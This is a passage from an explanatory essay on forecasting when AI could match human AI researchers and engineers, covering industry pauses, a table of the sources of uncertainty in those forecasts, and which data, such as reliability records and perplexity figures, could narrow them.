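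These pauses had little visible effect on the trend. OpenAI published the safety report for a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. A delay of a few weeks is much smaller than the other uncertainties in these forecasts, but a longer delay might not be. In September, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed, according to The Indian Express.

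The AI Futures Project's forecasts deliberately leave out the possibility of a slowdown, which makes them easy to misread. For example, if there is a 60% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 without a slowdown, and a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it, then the chance that it arrives in 2027 is 0.6 × 0.75, or 45%. The forecasters want a pause, so they hope the chance of a slowdown turns out to be high.

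If training paused, companies could keep adopting existing models and might catch up with what those models can do. AI's share of ordinary engineering would then keep rising for a while, but the tasks that no current model can do would stay with people for longer.

### Which uncertainties better data could reduce

The calculations above roughly show how much each source of uncertainty matters. Where the table gives two numbers of days, the first is based on METR's 89-day doubling time and the second on its 196-day doubling time.

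| Source of uncertainty | Effect on the date | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Undefined endpoint | Possibly years, if people can still improve the work of AI that could do it alone | An agreed definition, which data can't supply |
| Saturated measures | 240 or 530 days between the ends of Mythos Preview's confidence interval | Longer test tasks, and results on companies' own work |
| Reliability | 700 or 1,550 days between a 50% and a 99% success rate | Records of failures by kind of task |
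| Feedback from AI research | 440 to 1,000 days in the example with seven doublings | Repeated outside audits of several AI companies |
| Adoption | Months at a start-up, probably years at some large firms | Records of engineers' hours at ordinary firms |
| New tasks | Unknown, because nobody can list the tasks yet | Task lists that someone updates every year |
| Deliberate pauses | From weeks to however long companies or governments decide | Very little |

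Reliability data would be the best to collect first, since reliability has a large effect and companies already have much of the data. They would have to record which tasks agents failed, how serious the failures were and how long people took to notice them. Better data on feedback would be just as valuable, but companies have a strong reason to keep it secret, as Anthropic did with much of METR's evidence.

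Companies can publish some measures without revealing much. In *AI #196*, thezvi reports that in November OpenAI published how the perplexity of its models had improved during pretraining, the first stage of training, and suggested that other companies do the same. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Unlike a benchmark with a fixed set of tasks, it doesn't run out of harder questions, so it can help show whether progress is accelerating. But nobody knows how low a model's perplexity must be before a company can stop checking the model's changes to a payment system.
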